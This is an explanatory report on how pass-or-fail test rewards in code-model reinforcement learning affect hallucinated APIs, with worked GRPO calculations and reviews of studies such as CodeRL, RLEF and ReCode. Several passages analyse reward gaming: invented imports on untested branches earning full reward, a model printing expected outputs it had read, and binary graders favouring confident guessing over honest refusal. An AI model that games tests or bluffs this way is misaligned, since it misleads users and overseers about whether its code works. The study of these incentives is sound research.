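# Training code models on test results and its effect on hallucinated code

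## What a pass-or-fail reward can teach in theory

Code models are language models that write computer programs. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the score that each attempt receives. Running the programs against tests is a common way to compute the score. Such training rewards programs that work, but it may or may not reduce hallucinated code, which relies on something that does not exist or is presented as doing something it cannot do. A program that imports a package nobody ever published is hallucinated code. A program that uses only real functions but sorts a list in the wrong order is an ordinary wrong solution.

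The training system computes the score, called an execution-based reward, by running the model's program against a test suite, a set of inputs with their expected behaviour. The reward is usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. What a model can learn from this reward depends on how the training method uses it to update the model's weights. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It scores each attempt (one complete answer from the model) against other attempts at the same task.

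### A group of eight attempts

For each task the model writes a group of G attempts, and each attempt gets a number called its advantage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatically computed rewards, give the formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

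Training raises the probability of an attempt's tokens (the word fragments a model writes one by one) if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

If two of the eight programs in a group pass, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The calculation is the same for each of the six failures, even though they fail for quite different reasons.

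| Attempts | What the model wrote | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A correct program | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | A program that calls a method the library does not have, and crashes | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | A program built on real functions whose loop has a wrong bound | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | A refusal: the model says that it cannot solve the task | 0 | −0.58 |

So the update discourages the invented method, which is the simplest reason to expect this kind of training to reduce invented code. But it discourages ordinary mistakes and honest refusals just as strongly, because the reward is the same for all three.

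The penalty for a failing attempt depends on the difficulty of the task. If a fraction m of the group passes, each failing attempt gets −√(m/(1−m)). This is −0.38 when one attempt in eight passes and −2.65 when seven in eight pass, so an invented call is penalized seven times as heavily on the easier task. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but the ratio is still seven.

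### Code that no test runs

Suppose one of the two passing programs has a branch for an unusual file format that imports a package nobody ever published. No test supplies such a file. Python looks for a package only when execution reaches the import line, so the program passes and receives +1.73 on all its tokens, and the update reinforces the invented import along with the rest. A Java compiler would have rejected an unresolved import before any test ran, so the same mistake can be rewarded in Python and penalized in Java.

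The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if the bad import is equally common in passing and failing attempts, the updates for and against it cancel on average and training leaves the habit unchanged. Over many groups, the habit grows if the import tends to be more common in passing attempts, for instance because programs that handle more special cases pass more often and also contain more untested branches.

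A pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to any two programs that behave alike on every test input, whatever else they contain. The differences it misses are not limited to dead branches. A program can call an invented function inside an exception handler, catch the resulting error and fall back on something that works. A comment can promise support for time zones that the code lacks. Both programs earn full reward if their outputs match. Gupta and Joshi draw a similar conclusion from an idealized analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model. Because the analysis holds for any binary reward, they conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including incorrect programs. This report covers the theory of how much damage such faulty tests do alongside the experiments on wrong solutions that pass.

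### Tasks the model rarely solves

If all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. On a hard task, this usually happens because all eight attempts fail. If each attempt passes with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1−p)^G, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1−p)^G.

| Chance that one attempt passes | At least one pass in a group of 8 | At least one pass in a group of 16 | Attempts needed for an even chance of one pass |
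|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 7 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 693 |

At p = 0.01, about twelve groups in thirteen give no signal. At p = 0.001, 124 in 125 give none. Doubling the group size roughly doubles the chance of a signal but also doubles the compute, so larger groups do not solve the problem. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their starting model solved none of a family of synthetic programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward stagnated until they added a warm-up phase that gave partial credit.

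Partial credit rewards a program for the share of tests it passes. It gives more groups a usable signal, because two failing programs seldom fail the same number of tests. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that it can still leave the model worse than the plain pass-or-fail reward, and attributes this to the make-up of test suites. When the model Qwen3-8B was run on TACO, a collection of programming problems, more than nine tests in ten were easy before training on 53% of the problems, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed them. Easy tests therefore dominate the group mean. Suppose nine tests out of ten are easy. A program that passes only those nine scores 0.9, while a program that passes the hard test but fails two easy ones scores 0.8. If most of the group scores 0.9, the update makes the only program that passed the hard test less likely.

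Partial credit also weakens the penalty for hallucinated code. Suppose a program calls a nonexistent method on a branch that only one of ten tests reaches, and passes the other nine. Its reward is 0 if it must pass every test, but 0.9 if the reward is the fraction of tests passed.

### Why guessing beats refusing

The refusal in the group of eight earned 0, the same as a crash. Attempting a task earns p on average, where p is the chance of passing. So even when a model is unsure of its answer, attempting never scores worse on average than refusing, and it scores better if there is any chance of passing. Guessing a method name is still the better choice when the guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

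A penalty changes this. Let a failing program cost c, while a refusal still earns 0. An attempt is then worth p − c(1−p), which is above zero only if

p > c/(1+c)

With c = 1, the model should attempt a task only if it has more than a 50% chance of passing. The threshold is 75% with c = 3 and 90% with c = 9.

In the group of eight, setting c = 1 gives two rewards of 1, five of −1 and one of 0. The passing programs now get about +1.60, the failing ones −0.73, and the refusal, which was negative before, +0.44. This is consistent with the threshold, since only two of the seven real attempts succeeded.

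On rare tasks, however, a penalty high enough to stop bluffing also suppresses the attempts through which a model might have learned to solve the task, at least while p stays below the threshold. Take a group with seven failures, one refusal and no pass. The plain reward produces no update. With the penalty, the refusal gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the model learns to refuse the task. Each such update makes attempts rarer, which lowers the chance of ever finding the solution.

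*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known statement of the guessing argument, for language models in general. It compares models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A grader is binary, in the paper's terms, if it gives only 1 or 0 and always gives 0 to an abstention, such as "I don't know". The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response to a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Some answer must be right and the number of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a positive chance of scoring 1, while an abstention always scores 0. The paper also examines ten popular benchmarks and finds binary grading in nine, including SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and unit tests grade the repairs.

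*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how grading can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores about −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

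Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss evaluations, which shape models indirectly through developers' choices of data, architecture and algorithm. An execution-based reward is a binary grader that determines the weight updates itself, so the incentive acts on the model more directly than it would through a leaderboard. However, their measurements come from factual questions, and they did not train a model under either scoring rule. The theorem also describes the best response to a grader, which a finite training run may not reach.

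The assumption that a right answer exists does not hold for unsatisfiable requests, which ask for something no program can do with the named library. If the tests are sound, every attempt at such a request fails, so refusals and bluffs both earn 0 and GRPO makes no update. The plain reward therefore punishes refusal only on the solvable tasks that fill a training set, but the model may learn to avoid refusing unsatisfiable requests too. Later experiments on requests without a correct answer test whether this happens.

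Incentives may not fully explain overconfidence, however. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that binary grading favours guessing, but also lists other causes. For example, human raters reward confident answers during training, and models lack a mechanism for separating what they do not know from what is inherently ambiguous. A penalty works only as well as the model's estimate of p, and the 2026 paper has evidence of this difficulty. Kalai and colleagues told four of the leading models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how the scoring worked. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. The models may have kept a guessing habit from earlier training or misjudged their own accuracy, and the experiment does not separate the two.

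Kalai and colleagues call their own division of answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" incomplete. In code, for example, a useful answer may be a program with a warning that one method could be missing from the installed version, but the warning earns no credit in testing.

### One score for a whole program

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. In a failing program of two hundred tokens, the three tokens that name a nonexistent method are penalized as much as the correct loop above them. This is the credit assignment problem, which arises here because the score shows that the program failed but not where. Training therefore also makes the correct code in that program less probable, including any correct calls to the same library.

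Over enough groups, the error tends to average out because correct loops also appear in passing programs and are rewarded there. Spreading the score therefore mostly makes learning slower and noisier, which matters most when few attempts pass.

Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, propose a remedy that uses execution traces, which record a program's variables as it runs. They illustrate it with a function that should return the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The model's version is correct except that it compares two numbers with "greater than or equal" instead of "greater than". As a result, for the list 1, 3, 3, 5 it returns 4 instead of 3.

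The method works in four steps:

- It sorts each attempt into one of four classes: correct, crashed, too different in structure from a known correct solution to compare with it, or comparable but failing the tests.
- For an attempt that is comparable but fails, it runs both programs on the first failing test and records their variables after each block of code.
- A second language model lines up the two traces and finds the earliest block at which they differ. In the example this is the comparison of 3 with 3.
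- The whole advantage of the attempt goes to the tokens of that block, and all other tokens get zero.

Starting from a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, ordinary GRPO reached 79.0% on HumanEval and 67.4% on MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. The trace method reached 82.1% and 68.9% but took 18% longer to train. The difference on HumanEval is about five of its 164 problems. Directing the advantage at a randomly chosen executed block gave 79.6%, which suggests that most of the gain came from finding the right block. Finding the right block requires a capable second model. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared the traces, the results were 78.9% and 66.1%, no better than ordinary GRPO. The method also needs a correct solution for every training task.

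The class of crashed programs is the most relevant one for invented APIs (functions, methods or parameters that the named library does not have). The paper's main definition of this class includes runtime errors, and the interpreter reports where the error occurred, so the full penalty applies to the line that made the bad call. However, an appendix limits the class to programs that fail to parse or compile, which would exclude invented methods in Python. Kumar and colleagues measured only the share of correct programs, so it remains unknown whether the more targeted penalty reduces invention.

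Neither version helps with the invented import on the untested branch, because both still spread a correct program's reward evenly over all its tokens. StepCoder, an older method that the paper uses for comparison, updates the model only on code that ran. The import would then get zero instead of a share of +1.73, so training would no longer reinforce it but would not remove it either.

### Choosing known functions and learning new ones

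A model can come to invent fewer APIs either by using functions it learned earlier more often or by learning new ones. A pass-or-fail reward readily produces the first change. Suppose a model writes the real method name in 30% of attempts and a plausible invention in the rest. A group of eight attempts will nearly always contain both, the programs with the real name can pass, and repeated updates make the real name more probable. The knowledge was already in the weights before this training, and the reward only made the model use it more consistently.

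A new function is harder to learn, because a reward of 0 doesn't show the model what the right name was. Documentation would provide the name, and an error message might provide part of it or at least identify the call that failed. But in the basic form of GRPO, the model receives only the 0 when its code crashes. Unless the training system adds the error text or the documentation to the prompt, the model has to write the real name by chance before it can be rewarded for using it.

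A model can sometimes, in effect, learn a new function by guessing its name. Libraries follow naming conventions, so a model that knows a function for reading one file format may guess the name of the equivalent function for another. If the guess is right, the reward reinforces it. The odds fall fast when several guesses must all be right, though. If a program needs three unfamiliar calls and the model guesses each correctly one time in ten, the program passes one time in a thousand, assuming the guesses are independent. By the formula above, a group of eight attempts then has a 0.8% chance of containing a success.

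The theory of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, suggests where such gaps lie. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated model's rate of false statements after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appeared exactly once. Function names are more regular than birthdays, so the bound does not transfer directly, but a rarely used parameter of a small library is close to an arbitrary fact. The model most needs new information in such cases, but the reward provides the least there because p is tiny and most groups give no update.

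Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is for skills in general. Sun and colleagues describe the sceptical view that such training only improves skills the starting model already had, and offer their own puzzles as a counterexample. However, problem-solving strategies differ from a library's method names, because a model can build a strategy from steps it already knows and check the result against the tests, whereas the names are whatever the library's developers happened to choose.

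A model can also stop inventing a library's functions by no longer using the library. If it writes the date arithmetic itself with basic operations and the tests pass, it gets the same reward of 1 as it would for using the library correctly. The number of invented APIs then falls even though the model has learned nothing more about the library.

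## Training experiments that measured correctness

Researchers trained code models on test results before GRPO existed, and their early rewards distinguished between kinds of failure. In *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues trained the 770-million-parameter model CodeT5 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites. They gave each program the model wrote one of four scores.

| What happened | Reward |
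|---|---|
| The program did not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashed while running | −0.6 |
| It ran but failed at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passed every test | +1.0 |

A call to an invented function normally crashes a Python program, so the penalty was twice that for a wrong result. Each update to the model depended on the difference between a program's score and that of a reference program, which the model wrote by always choosing its most likely next token. If the reference program crashed and another attempt only failed a test, that attempt scored 0.3 higher and became more likely. The model could therefore learn from problems that none of its programs solved.

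Le and colleagues also trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the test outcome of a program. They used its predictions to weight each token separately, an early answer to the credit assignment problem. The trained model solved 2.20% of the APPS test problems in one attempt with the critic, compared with 1.62% when all tokens had equal weight.

*CodeRL* raised the number of test problems solved only slightly, from 100 to 110 out of 5,000 (2.00% to 2.20%). The starting model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions. After the additional training, it solved more interview-level problems (45 instead of 31) but slightly fewer introductory ones (62 instead of 66). The paper's headline figure of 2.69% also includes a search at answer time, in which the system tries programs on the examples in the problem statement and repairs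 those that fail. Training helped only when it combined the reward with further imitation. Further imitation alone lowered the score to 1.50%, and the reward alone lowered it to 1.64%.

### How the errors shifted

Le and colleagues sorted 200 programs per problem by outcome, with and without their method. With the method, the shares of compile errors and failed tests fell, while the shares of passing programs and runtime errors rose. Invented names in Python count as runtime errors, but the rise in runtime errors is compatible with more invention, less invention or no change, because Python reports syntax errors before it runs anything. A program with both a missing bracket and an invented function therefore counts as a compile error. If training fixes only the bracket, the same invented function causes a runtime error.

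The paper also breaks down the trained model's runtime errors by type. The most common were index, value and type errors, many of them from code that reads the test input. Python raises a name error for an unknown function and an attribute error for an unknown method, and neither was among the most common types, but an invented parameter raises a type error. The breakdown covers only the trained model, so it cannot show whether training made any of these errors rarer.

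In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) used the same four scores for tasks that had tests. Their method, PPOCoder, also rewards code that resembles a reference solution in structure and data flow, and penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting version. Two of their tasks, code completion and code translation, had no tests, so the main score was +1 if the code compiled and −1 if it did not.

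In the completion task, a 220-million-parameter CodeT5 filled in the last 25 tokens of Python methods. Training raised the share of completed methods that compiled from 52.14% to 97.68%, but the share that exactly matched the original code rose only from 42.61% to 42.63%. Python's compiler doesn't check that names exist, so a method that calls invented functions can still compile.

The translation results are more informative because Java's compiler looks up names. For programs translated from Python into Java, the compilation rate rose from 62.74% to 92.70%. A call to a method that the compiler can't find stops compilation, so at most about 37% of the translations contained such a call before training and at most about 7% afterwards. These upper limits are the closest these early experiments come to measuring invented APIs. The true shares may be lower, because type mismatches and missing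 declarations also stop compilation. The programs were exercises in algorithms and data structures, which seldom need unfamiliar libraries.

Two later methods gave the model more detailed feedback. RLTF (2023), by Jiate Liu and colleagues, took into account how many tests a program passed. StepCoder (2024), by Shihan Dou and colleagues, distinguished kinds of compiler and runtime error and updated the model only on the parts of the code that ran. In both methods, the model still received the test and compiler results only as numbers.

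### Letting the model read the error message

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, put the test results into the conversation itself. They trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on CodeContests, a set of difficult competitive programming problems. Each training episode runs as follows:

1. The model reads a problem and writes a Python program.
2. The system runs the program on the public tests, a handful of examples that come with the problem (often just one).
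3. If a test fails, the system adds a message to the conversation. It gives the failing input with the expected and actual outputs, the stack trace of a crash, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory. The model then tries again, up to three programs in total.
4. Once a program passes the public tests, or after the third try, the system also runs private tests that the model never sees. The reward is +1 if the final program passes everything and −1 otherwise. Any response without valid code costs 0.2.

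The private tests are needed because the messages reveal expected outputs, so a model rewarded only on the public tests could earn the reward by printing the answer it had just read.

Suppose a program calls `reverse` on a string. Python lists have that method but strings don't, so the program crashes. If the model receives only a score, the failure can help it only in later attempts, after many weight updates. A stack trace shows which line failed and that strings have no attribute called `reverse`, though not what would work instead. The model can then replace the call on its next try without any change to its weights, and if the new program passes, the reward reinforces the repair.

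The table gives the share of CodeContests test problems solved with up to three programs.

| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations | 10.0% | 27.2% |
| Reward for a single program, no messages in training | 10.9% | 32.9% |
| Three tries per problem, but no messages | 10.9% | not reported |
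| Full method | 16.0% | 40.1% |

*RLEF* found that the reward barely helped the smaller model unless the model could read the messages. The larger model gained 5.4 points from a reward for single programs and 12.6 from the full method. When the researchers swapped in messages from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs.

This training can teach a model to repair errors without teaching it to avoid them. The final reward also counts towards earlier tries, so a program with an invented method that the model corrects on its second try earns the same +1 as one that was right the first time. Training therefore discourages inventing methods only to the extent that doing so lowers the chance of success by the third try. Consistent with this, the 8B model's score without feedback fell from 11.6% before training to 9.5% after, although the 70B model's score rose from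 25.9% to 30.3%.

Both trained models produced fewer wrong outputs on their first try but exceeded the time limit more often. On later tries they recovered better from every type of failure, including crashes. But Gehring and colleagues put all crashes into one class, so a call to a missing method can't be told apart from an out-of-range index error.

### Five rewards compared

A model that writes code outside such a system gets no error message, so the choice of reward during training still matters. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

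- *Format* checks whether the answer contains code that a program can extract.
- *Syntax* checks whether that code parses.
- *Similarity* compares the code with a reference solution, both as text and as a syntax tree.
- *Static checking* uses the score from Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code without running it.
- *Execution* is the share of tests that the program passes.

Researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on the 1,438 problems in the hard part of AceCode-87k, a dataset of programming tasks with tests. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write code from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, first on HumanEval and then on LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems.

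| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 88.4 / 29.7 | 84.8 / 33.4 | 65.2 / 13.4 | 70.1 / 17.4 |
| Format | 88.4 / 29.8 | 84.1 / 34.1 | 62.2 / 12.6 | 64.0 / 18.2 |
| Syntax | 89.6 / 29.5 | 84.1 / 33.2 | 49.4 / 10.0 | 66.5 / 16.7 |
| Similarity | 86.6 / 28.0 | 84.1 / 33.6 | 68.9 / 7.1 | 64.0 / 18.8 |
| Static checking | 85.4 / 30.0 | 85.4 / 33.7 | 67.7 / 15.5 | 73.8 / 18.9 |
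| Execution | 91.5 / 29.1 | 84.8 / 33.6 | 59.1 / 12.3 | 68.3 / 19.9 |

The execution reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score by 3.1 points, more than any other reward, but the model's LiveCodeBench score fell by 0.6 points. The HumanEval gain amounts to five problems and comes from a single training run. Ouyang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder on the easy part of the dataset, where the format reward alone produced the same HumanEval score of 91.5%. That reward doesn't check what a program does, so the HumanEval gain alone doesn't show that the model learned from the tests.

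Static checking beat execution on at least three of the five benchmarks for each of the other three models. The researchers conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to execution, especially because running the tests roughly doubled the training time of Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder. The MBPP results suggest that static checking is less effective for edge cases, though. It beat execution for all four models on the original tests, but on MBPP+, which adds edge cases to those tests, execution matched or beat it for all four, by up to 2.2 points. Edge cases depend on what a program does when it runs, which a static checker largely cannot judge.

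For hallucinated code, static checking has an advantage that the benchmark scores don't measure. Pylint reports undefined names even in branches that no test reaches. It can also penalize an invented method without penalizing a wrong loop bound, but only if it detects that the method doesn't exist. Often it can't, because it must first infer the object's type, and Python code seldom declares types.

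The Pylint score is also an imprecise measure of invented names because it includes style. By default, Pylint counts an error five times as heavily as a style complaint and divides the total by the number of statements. One undefined name in a program of 20 statements lowers the reward from 1 to 0.75, and so do five badly formatted lines. A model can raise its score by tidying its code without removing any invented names. Ouyang and colleagues report only how many problems each model solved, so their experiment doesn't show whether training reduced invented names or improved style.

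Tests check behaviour and static analysis covers code that the tests miss, which is a reason to combine the two rewards. The closest combination in the study summed rewards for format, syntax, static checking and execution. Qwen2.5-Coder then scored 87.2% on HumanEval and 30.8% on LiveCodeBench, a small loss on one benchmark and a small gain on the other. DiffuCoder fell to 57.3% and 6.5%, but introducing the same four rewards in stages brought it back to 64.6% and 13.8%, roughly where it had started.

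### A maths reward tested on code

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the gains from reinforcement learning. It compared two versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data. One had supervised fine-tuning only, and the other also had reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The table gives pass@1 and pass@8, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

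| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, supervised | Pass@1, reinforcement | Pass@8, supervised | Pass@8, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HumanEval | 41.96% | 40.63% | 50.58% | 51.86% |
| 7B, MBPP | 28.29% | 27.12% | 32.60% | 30.46% |
| 13B, HumanEval | 44.78% | 45.34% | 59.00% | 54.35% |
| 13B, MBPP | 35.27% | 37.36% | 41.09% | 41.84% |
| 32B, HumanEval | 53.43% | 54.26% | 65.69% | 64.54% |
| 32B, MBPP | 39.83% | 38.05% | 46.07% | 41.97% |

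Each version scores higher in three of the six comparisons when given one attempt, and the supervised version scores higher in four of the six when given eight. In mathematics, by contrast, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's pass@1 on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 17.75% to 74.27%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the method works less well for code because the reward measures less directly whether a program is correct.

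The training data may offer a simpler explanation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, describes a reinforcement learning stage for the 7B and 13B models that used maths problems and instructions with checkable constraints, but no programs to run against tests. The constraint prompts came from an earlier project, *Tulu 3* (2024), which also rewarded only maths and exact instruction following and left more complex checks to future work. At these two sizes, LUMOS therefore measured whether training on maths and instructions carries over to code, and found that it mostly does not.

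The OLMo 2 versions compared also differ in direct preference optimization, a stage before reinforcement learning that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage may have raised or lowered the code scores by itself. The models' successor, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), would allow a better test because its reinforcement learning data include coding problems with generated test cases.

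The LUMOS results are compatible with the gains in CodeRL and RLEF, where the rewards came from running code. In both papers, reinforcement learning also scored higher than further supervised fine-tuning, by 0.7 points on APPS for CodeT5 in CodeRL and by nearly 13 points on CodeContests for the 70B Llama model in RLEF. The RLEF comparison is more convincing because the conversations used for fine-tuning were successful solutions to the training problems. Even there, reinforcement learning had more information because it could also learn from failures.

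### Different errors behind the same pass rate

None of these experiments counted invented functions or packages before and after training, and pass rates cannot replace those counts. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks before training and 70 afterwards, quite different changes could have produced that gain.

| Outcome | Before training | After: fewer invented APIs | After: fewer other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
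| Passes the tests | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Fails because of an invented API | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Fails for another reason | 25 | 25 | 15 |

In the last column, invented APIs account for half of all failures, up from three in eight, although the number of affected programs hasn't changed. These counts don't include invented code in untested branches.

The benchmarks make the second kind of improvement more likely. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short, self-contained tasks, and competitive programming problems mostly call for algorithms and input handling. A model can solve nearly all of them with Python's built-in functions and a few standard modules, which it saw many times in pretraining. These problems therefore leave little hallucinated code to reduce, and a large gain on them doesn't show how the model would handle a small library with an unfamiliar interface.

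These experiments would need only modest additions to measure hallucinated code directly. Researchers could save the error type of every failing program before and after training, and count unknown names, missing attributes, unexpected parameters and failed imports separately. They would also have to check the error messages, because ordinary mistakes, such as a misspelt variable, raise name errors too. For code that never ran, they could compare every import and call with the installed version of each library. Experiments that train models on changed APIs come closer to measuring hallucination this way, because their tasks depend on particular functions.

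## Experiments on invented and outdated APIs

Models are most likely to get an API wrong when it was rare in their training data. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured this with CloudAPIBench, 622 short Python tasks that each require one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud libraries. They estimated how often models had seen each function by counting its appearances in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. A call was valid if its arguments fitted an empty stand-in function with the same parameters as the real one. The table gives the share of valid calls.

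| Model | Over 100 occurrences | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |

GPT-4o solved 90.2% of HumanEval, so it struggled with knowing particular functions rather than with programming. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Some invalid calls involved real functions rather than invented APIs, either with the wrong arguments or in place of the correct function.

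Functions that exist only inside one company's project are rarer still. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Huawei that tested four open models of similar age. The models hallucinated 12.75% of calls to third-party libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions.

Adding documentation to the prompt raised GPT-4o's share of valid calls to the rarest functions from 38.58% to 47.94%, so more than half were still invalid. But when the search for documentation often returned the wrong page, the share of valid calls to common functions fell by 39.02 percentage points.

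Tests with the small model StarCoder2-3B show both effects more clearly. Adding the right function's parameter list to the prompt raised the model's average share of valid calls from 41.80% to 86.82%, while adding only the function's name raised it to 52.73%. When half the retrieved pages were wrong, the share of valid calls to common functions fell from 84.39% to 67.32%, because the wrong pages caused errors on functions the model could already call correctly. Jain and colleagues therefore looked up documentation only if the model's first answer named a function that doesn't exist or was given with low confidence. This raised GPT-4o's overall result by 8.20 points.

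### Training a model to follow update notes

A model may have learned an outdated version of an API. A note in the prompt about the change often doesn't help, because the model still relies on what it learned earlier. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to follow such notes.

They collected 1,786 examples from the release notes of nine Python libraries, including NumPy, Pandas and PyTorch. For each change, GPT-4 wrote code using the old API and equivalent code using the new one, and five students checked the results. According to one note, NumPy's cross product will stop accepting two-dimensional vectors, so the new code adds a zero as a third coordinate.

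During training, the model reads the note and the old code, reasons in text and writes the new version. It gains or loses one point for the format of its answer. A second score depends on the code:

- Code that does not parse gets −2.
- Code that parses gets 3.5 × similarity − 1.5, where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and falls with the number of edits that separate the code from the reference answer.

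An exact copy of the reference gets 2, and code with a similarity of 0.8 gets 1.3. No program runs, so this is not an execution-based reward.

Wu and colleagues considered the test pass rate but rejected it, arguing that the aim is to carry code over to a new version and that whether the code is correct is a separate matter. They did not train a model on test results for comparison. Their choice also avoids rewarding programs that ignore the note but pass every test, which can happen because deprecated functions often keep working for several versions.

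Scoring by similarity also penalizes correct code that differs from the reference, and it barely distinguishes a real name from a wrong one that is almost identical. If a 200-character answer has one wrong letter in a method name, it crashes but still scores 1.98 out of 2. GRPO ranks that answer below an exact copy of the reference, but it may rank an answer with the right method and different variable names even lower.

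The researchers also compared rewards by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO. A reward for format alone lowered the share of test tasks solved by 2.3 percentage points, and adding exact match with the reference lowered it by 1.2. Rewarding similarity raised it by 5.4 points, or by 7.4 with the syntax check. Exact match gives all attempts in a group the same reward more often than similarity does, and identical rewards produce no update.

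The final test used CodeUpdateArena, a set of 670 tasks based on made-up changes to 54 functions in seven Python packages. The model reads a note on the change and writes a complete function, which must pass at least three tests, whereas in training it only rewrites existing code. The table also includes results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, to show the effect on general coding. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, leaves out groups whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect.

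| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeUpdateArena | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, CodeUpdateArena | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 84.1% | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| GRPO | 74.6% | 82.3% | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| DAPO | 78.7% | 81.7% | 63.6% | 68.9% |

After training with DAPO, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the untrained 32-billion-parameter version, which solved 75.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples improved Qwen only slightly and made DeepSeek worse. It also harmed general coding more than reinforcement learning did. Qwen's HumanEval+ scores differ by 13.9 points, but the paper's table states a loss of 11.7, so at least one of the paper's figures is wrong and the exact loss is uncertain. Reinforcement learning lowered the same model's score by only 1.8 to 2.4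 points.

Faulty tests also affected the scores. The researchers found errors in CodeUpdateArena, such as a test that used "degree" where the update note said "degrees". After they corrected these errors, untrained DeepSeek-Coder solved 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 46.8% in the benchmark's original paper. This 12.3-point difference is larger than the 4.5 points the model gained from training.

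In one example, a note describes a new second argument for Python's `math.degrees` that would let the function convert gradians (400 to a full circle) as well as radians. Before training, the model ignored the note and wrote its own conversion, with a factor half the correct size. After training, it called `math.degrees` with the second argument, as the note described.

In ordinary Python, `math.degrees` accepts only one argument, so the same call would be an invented API. The training made the model rely more on the prompt and less on its memory, which prevents errors only if the prompt is right. Most of the remaining failures were unrelated to the update. Wu and colleagues counted solved tasks, not invented or outdated calls, so the size of the effect on hallucination is unknown.

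### Libraries the model has never seen

A company's private library is an extreme case, because the model has seen neither its documentation nor code that uses it. Two studies from 2026 used recent public libraries as substitutes, ndonnx for building array computations and numba-cuda for programming graphics processors in Python. Both studies used the same two benchmarks, NdonnxEval with 169 tasks and NumbaEval with 187. Each task needs several functions and has about nine tests.

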